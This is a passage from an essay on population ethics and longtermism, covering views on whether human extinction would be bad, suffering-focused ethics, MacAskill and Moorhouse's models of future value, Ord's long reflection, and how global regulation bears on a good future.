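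Many people would reject all three views. They think that creating a miserable person is bad, but creating a happy one is neither good nor bad. Mogensen shows that this does not imply that extinction is better, even though any long future will contain some misery and its happy people would seem to count for nothing. If a world contains one person with a welfare of 5, adding a second person at 1 does not make it worse on this view. Giving both people 4 would be better than 5 and 1, since the total is higher and they are equal. So a world with two people at 4 cannot be worse than the original, which means that adding a happy person can cancel out a harm, in this case the first person's drop from 5 to 4.

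By similar reasoning, it can also cancel out a benefit, so someone who holds this view may be unable to say that survival is better than extinction, even if every future life is happy.

A forecast that considers only people could get even the sign of v wrong, because human survival also affects animals. Mogensen cites an average fall of 28% in the numbers of wild land vertebrates over forty years. On the total view, this decline counts against human survival if those animals' lives were worth living, and in its favour if they were not. American farmers raised almost nine billion chickens for meat in 2007, and scholars disagree about whether such chickens' lives are worth living.

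### Putting suffering first

Some people think that preventing suffering should come before everything else. The strictest version of this view, negative utilitarianism, ranks outcomes only by how much suffering they contain. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that its followers would have to approve of a weapon that killed everyone instantly and painlessly. Mogensen replies that killing only humans might not reduce total suffering, because other animals would go on suffering. An engineered human disease, for example, would probably spare most other species. The objection still applies to a weapon that killed all other animals too. Few philosophers today accept the strict view.

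Crisp (2021) makes a milder version of the argument, which is harder to dismiss. *Would extinction be so bad?* argues that there is so much suffering on Earth that the value of its continued existence is an open question. If no amount of pleasure can make up for the worst agony, Crisp writes, the best outcome might be to let an asteroid end all life at once. He claims only that extinction might be good, and that people should therefore study the question.

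The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence always harms a person, because a life's pains count against it but its pleasures are no advantage over never existing. Mogensen objects that Benatar also accepts that a life of mild pleasure and no pain, with wellbeing of, say, 1 in youth and 1 in old age, would be no worse than never existing. A life with wellbeing of 5 in youth and −1 in old age seems better than that one. If so, it cannot be worse than never existing, even though it contains some pain.

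MacAskill gives suffering extra weight but not absolute priority. He estimates that it counts roughly four to ten times as much as a comparable amount of happiness. At ten times, a future is good only if it contains more than ten units of happiness for every unit of suffering. Most people's lives might pass that test, but a civilization that farmed animals or exploited digital minds on a huge scale could easily fail it.

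People whose first priority is reducing suffering could still support global regulation. Many of them mainly fear s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, and a regulator could forbid anyone to create billions of minds that suffer. But they would have little reason to welcome regulation that only helped people survive and spread to other planets.

### Parfit's case for hope

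Parfit ended two volumes of *On What Matters* by discussing the survival of humanity. In the 2011 volume, quoted in MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), he wrote that humanity will survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" if people behave sensibly over the coming centuries. Their descendants could then spread through the galaxy. According to an extract in *Category Archives*, an online collection of quotations, he was also "inclined to believe" that the past had been worth it in hedonistic terms, because it had contained more happiness than suffering.

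Parfit (2017) wrote in *On What Matters* that life can be wonderful or terrible, and that "we shall increasingly have the power to make life good". Human history may be just beginning, so later people may achieve great goods that nobody can yet imagine. He did not think these would justify past suffering, but he thought some of our successors might create worlds that would have given everyone, "including those who suffered most, reasons to be glad that the Universe exists".

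His argument is strongest as a claim about what people could do. Medicine has already ended some of the worst kinds of pain, and nothing suggests that people have reached the limit. Ord likewise told the Future of Life Institute that he was "really optimistic about the future we could have if only we survive". Mogensen points out that Parfit wrote only that our descendants might make the future very good, which is a much weaker claim than that they will.

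In the same closing passage, Parfit gave a reason for doubt: rich people could easily prevent much of the suffering and many of the early deaths of the poorest, but they fail to do it. He compared those who see nothing wrong in this to people who believed they were justified in owning slaves. If people often don't use the power they have to relieve suffering, more power will not be enough to make the future good.

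### Why survival may not be enough

In his essays, MacAskill uses this doubt to argue about priorities. He thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but expects a surviving civilization to achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future, meaning roughly the top one in 10,000 of the futures that might happen. If we treat both figures as exact, the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best. Guaranteeing survival would raise that to 10%. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

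On the same figures, a regulator that removed all the risk but lowered the quality of the surviving future from 10% to 8% of the best would leave the expected value unchanged at 8%. A regulator could cancel the benefit of perfect safety by slightly discouraging new ideas for millions of years, even if it never became a tyranny.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give historical reasons to expect the quality of a long future to be low. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or similar wrongs, and often even the victims did not see them as wrong. They also imagine what they call a common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion happy people live in peace, do almost anything they like and hardly ever cause an animal to suffer. Even this world could fall far short of the best possible one. It might be far too small, or its people might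 mistreat digital minds, ban the most valuable experiences or use up its resources too quickly.

They illustrate the danger with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1, so one very low factor makes the whole product low. If the factors are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78 but their product is only 0.021. With five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average future is worth about 0.03, while the best one in a thousand are worth at least 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures reach half that value.

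The result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat animals well may also treat digital minds well. If all five factors always had the same value, the average future would be worth 0.17 instead of 0.03, and 13% of futures would reach half the value of the best one in a thousand. The model also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, since a product of positive numbers is never negative. It therefore can't represent a civilization that spreads suffering through the galaxy, which would do far more harm than one that fails to spread happiness.

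MacAskill and Moorhouse's way of measuring value is also open to challenge. They count a future as worth less than half the best if a coin toss between the best future and extinction would be better than having that future for certain. If most pleasant futures are worth so little, people should hope for a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction rather than the certainty of a world that seems wonderful. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, but add that choosing such a gamble for other people might be wrong. Many readers will think it more likely that the wonderful world is worth more than half the best.

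Another reply is that people might aim for the best future and reach it. They might come to agree on what is good, or a minority who knew what is good might trade with everyone else. For example, people who cared about distant galaxies could give up their share of the Earth to people who cared only about life here. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this possibility seriously but think future people are unlikely to reach the best future.

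MacAskill thinks the strongest objection is that nobody knows how to improve the quality of the distant future, so he claims only that improving it deserves about as much attention as ensuring survival. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) extend the argument to Bostrom's principle that reducing existential risk should be the overwhelming priority. They think the principle assumes that nearly all futures are either almost worthless or almost the best possible. If many futures fall in between, the values and institutions that become locked in could matter a great deal even without a catastrophe.

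### The long reflection

Given so much disagreement, Ord proposes postponing the final decision. The second phase of his strategy is the long reflection, when humanity would be safe and have "room to breathe" (*The Precipice*, quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*). People would have to compare theories of wellbeing and population, and decide what they owe to other minds and how far to change human nature. *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* describes proposals for a reflection lasting from centuries to millions of years and ending before anyone makes an irrevocable choice about civilization.

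Waiting can be worthwhile, as in an example MacAskill uses to discuss when to spend money. Suppose people today have a 60% chance of making the right decision and later people would have an 80% chance. Waiting is then better as long as it adds less than a 25% risk of catastrophe, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. At a risk of one in six per century, people could wait only one century before exceeding that limit. At one in a thousand, they could wait about 287 centuries. Unless the risk is low, a long reflection would probably end in disaster before it had done much good.

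The reflection would also require a ban on irreversible decisions, which is much broader than a ban on dangerous weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the first people to settle other star systems might capture nearly all the resources that anyone will ever reach, and that settlement could begin within years or decades if AI greatly speeds up industry. A regulator would have to stop anyone from leaving early, because a single fleet with a head start might be impossible to catch. It would also have to prevent any government from locking in its values with an AI-enforced constitution. Most people who wanted to do these things would hope to enjoy the results, so threats of punishment would deter them more effectively than they would deter the apocalyptic residual.

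In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure*, Ord (2020) asks whether people could write a "constitution for humanity" that keeps risk low but leaves other choices to later generations. He also asks whether a political chamber could represent people not yet born, and how to stop present-day interests from taking control of it.

*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* gives reasons to doubt that the stages can happen in the right order. Reaching safety may require large political changes, in which case people would settle important questions before the reflection began. MacAskill has suggested that people with enhanced intelligence might reflect better. But whether to enhance people is one of the main questions they would have to answer during the reflection, and a wrong choice could rule out the best future before the reflection started.

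Advanced AI creates a similar problem. If an AI could reason about ethics much better than people can, the reflection might take weeks instead of centuries. But its builders would first have to decide what it should value and how it should recognize a good argument, which are among the hardest parts of the reflection.

More discussion during a long reflection helps people get closer to the truth only if good arguments tend to persuade them more than bad ones do. Suppose 1,001 people vote independently between two futures. If each has a 51% chance of choosing the better one, the majority will be right about 74% of the time, but if each has only a 49% chance, that falls to about 26%, and a larger electorate would do even worse.

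These objections are much stronger against a single worldwide pause that ends in a final verdict than against the general advice to keep options open. MacAskill now prefers the broader idea of viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as any state of society that is on course for a nearly best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. The long reflection would be one example. He compares aiming for viatopia to lost travellers climbing to higher ground for a better view before they know where to go.

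### Conditions beyond safety

Freedom to revise values may be the most important of the other conditions, because without it people could not correct their mistakes about the rest. *Viatopia* recommends keeping many futures possible and giving people the ability and desire to examine what they value. A narrow ban on catastrophic weapons supports this freedom, since extinction would end it. Regulation threatens that freedom if inspectors also monitor opinions, or if nobody can amend the founding rules.

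Material plenty is useful whatever people want to achieve, and *Viatopia* lists it alongside scientific knowledge, peace and trade. Global regulation supports plenty by preventing wars, and makes little difference to it if only a few technologies are restricted. An overcautious regulator would threaten it. But plenty would not be enough by itself, since MacAskill and Moorhouse's common-sense utopia is rich and could still fall short of the best future.

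A fair distribution needs separate rules. An inspectorate that looks only for weapons would mostly leave the distribution unchanged, although a treaty that lets some states keep weapons forbidden to others, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, can preserve inequality. Regulation of space could do more to make the distribution fair, because if anybody could claim a star system by arriving first, a few people might own almost everything. Equal shares would avoid that, but MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that some owners might waste their shares or use them to do harm.

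People would also have to agree on how to measure inequality. Suppose one person has a welfare of 10 and another has 20, and then 998 more people arrive, all at 20. If inequality is the sum of the differences between every pair, it rises from 10 to 9,990. On the Gini coefficient, which adjusts for population size and average welfare, it falls from about 0.17 to 0.0005. Almost any long future increases inequality on the first measure but can greatly reduce it on the second.

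Moral concern for every being that can suffer is the condition that safety regulation is least likely to bring about. Inspectors looking for forbidden viruses have no reason to ask how farmers treat chickens, so regulation would usually neither help nor hurt. It would hurt if its founders permanently limited legal protection to humans, and help if it banned creating minds that suffer. Even generous rules could go wrong, as when MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine digital minds that receive full voting rights, multiply faster than people and soon control most of society. That would be a disaster if human values have special importance. If they do not, denying those minds a vote could be as serious a mistake.
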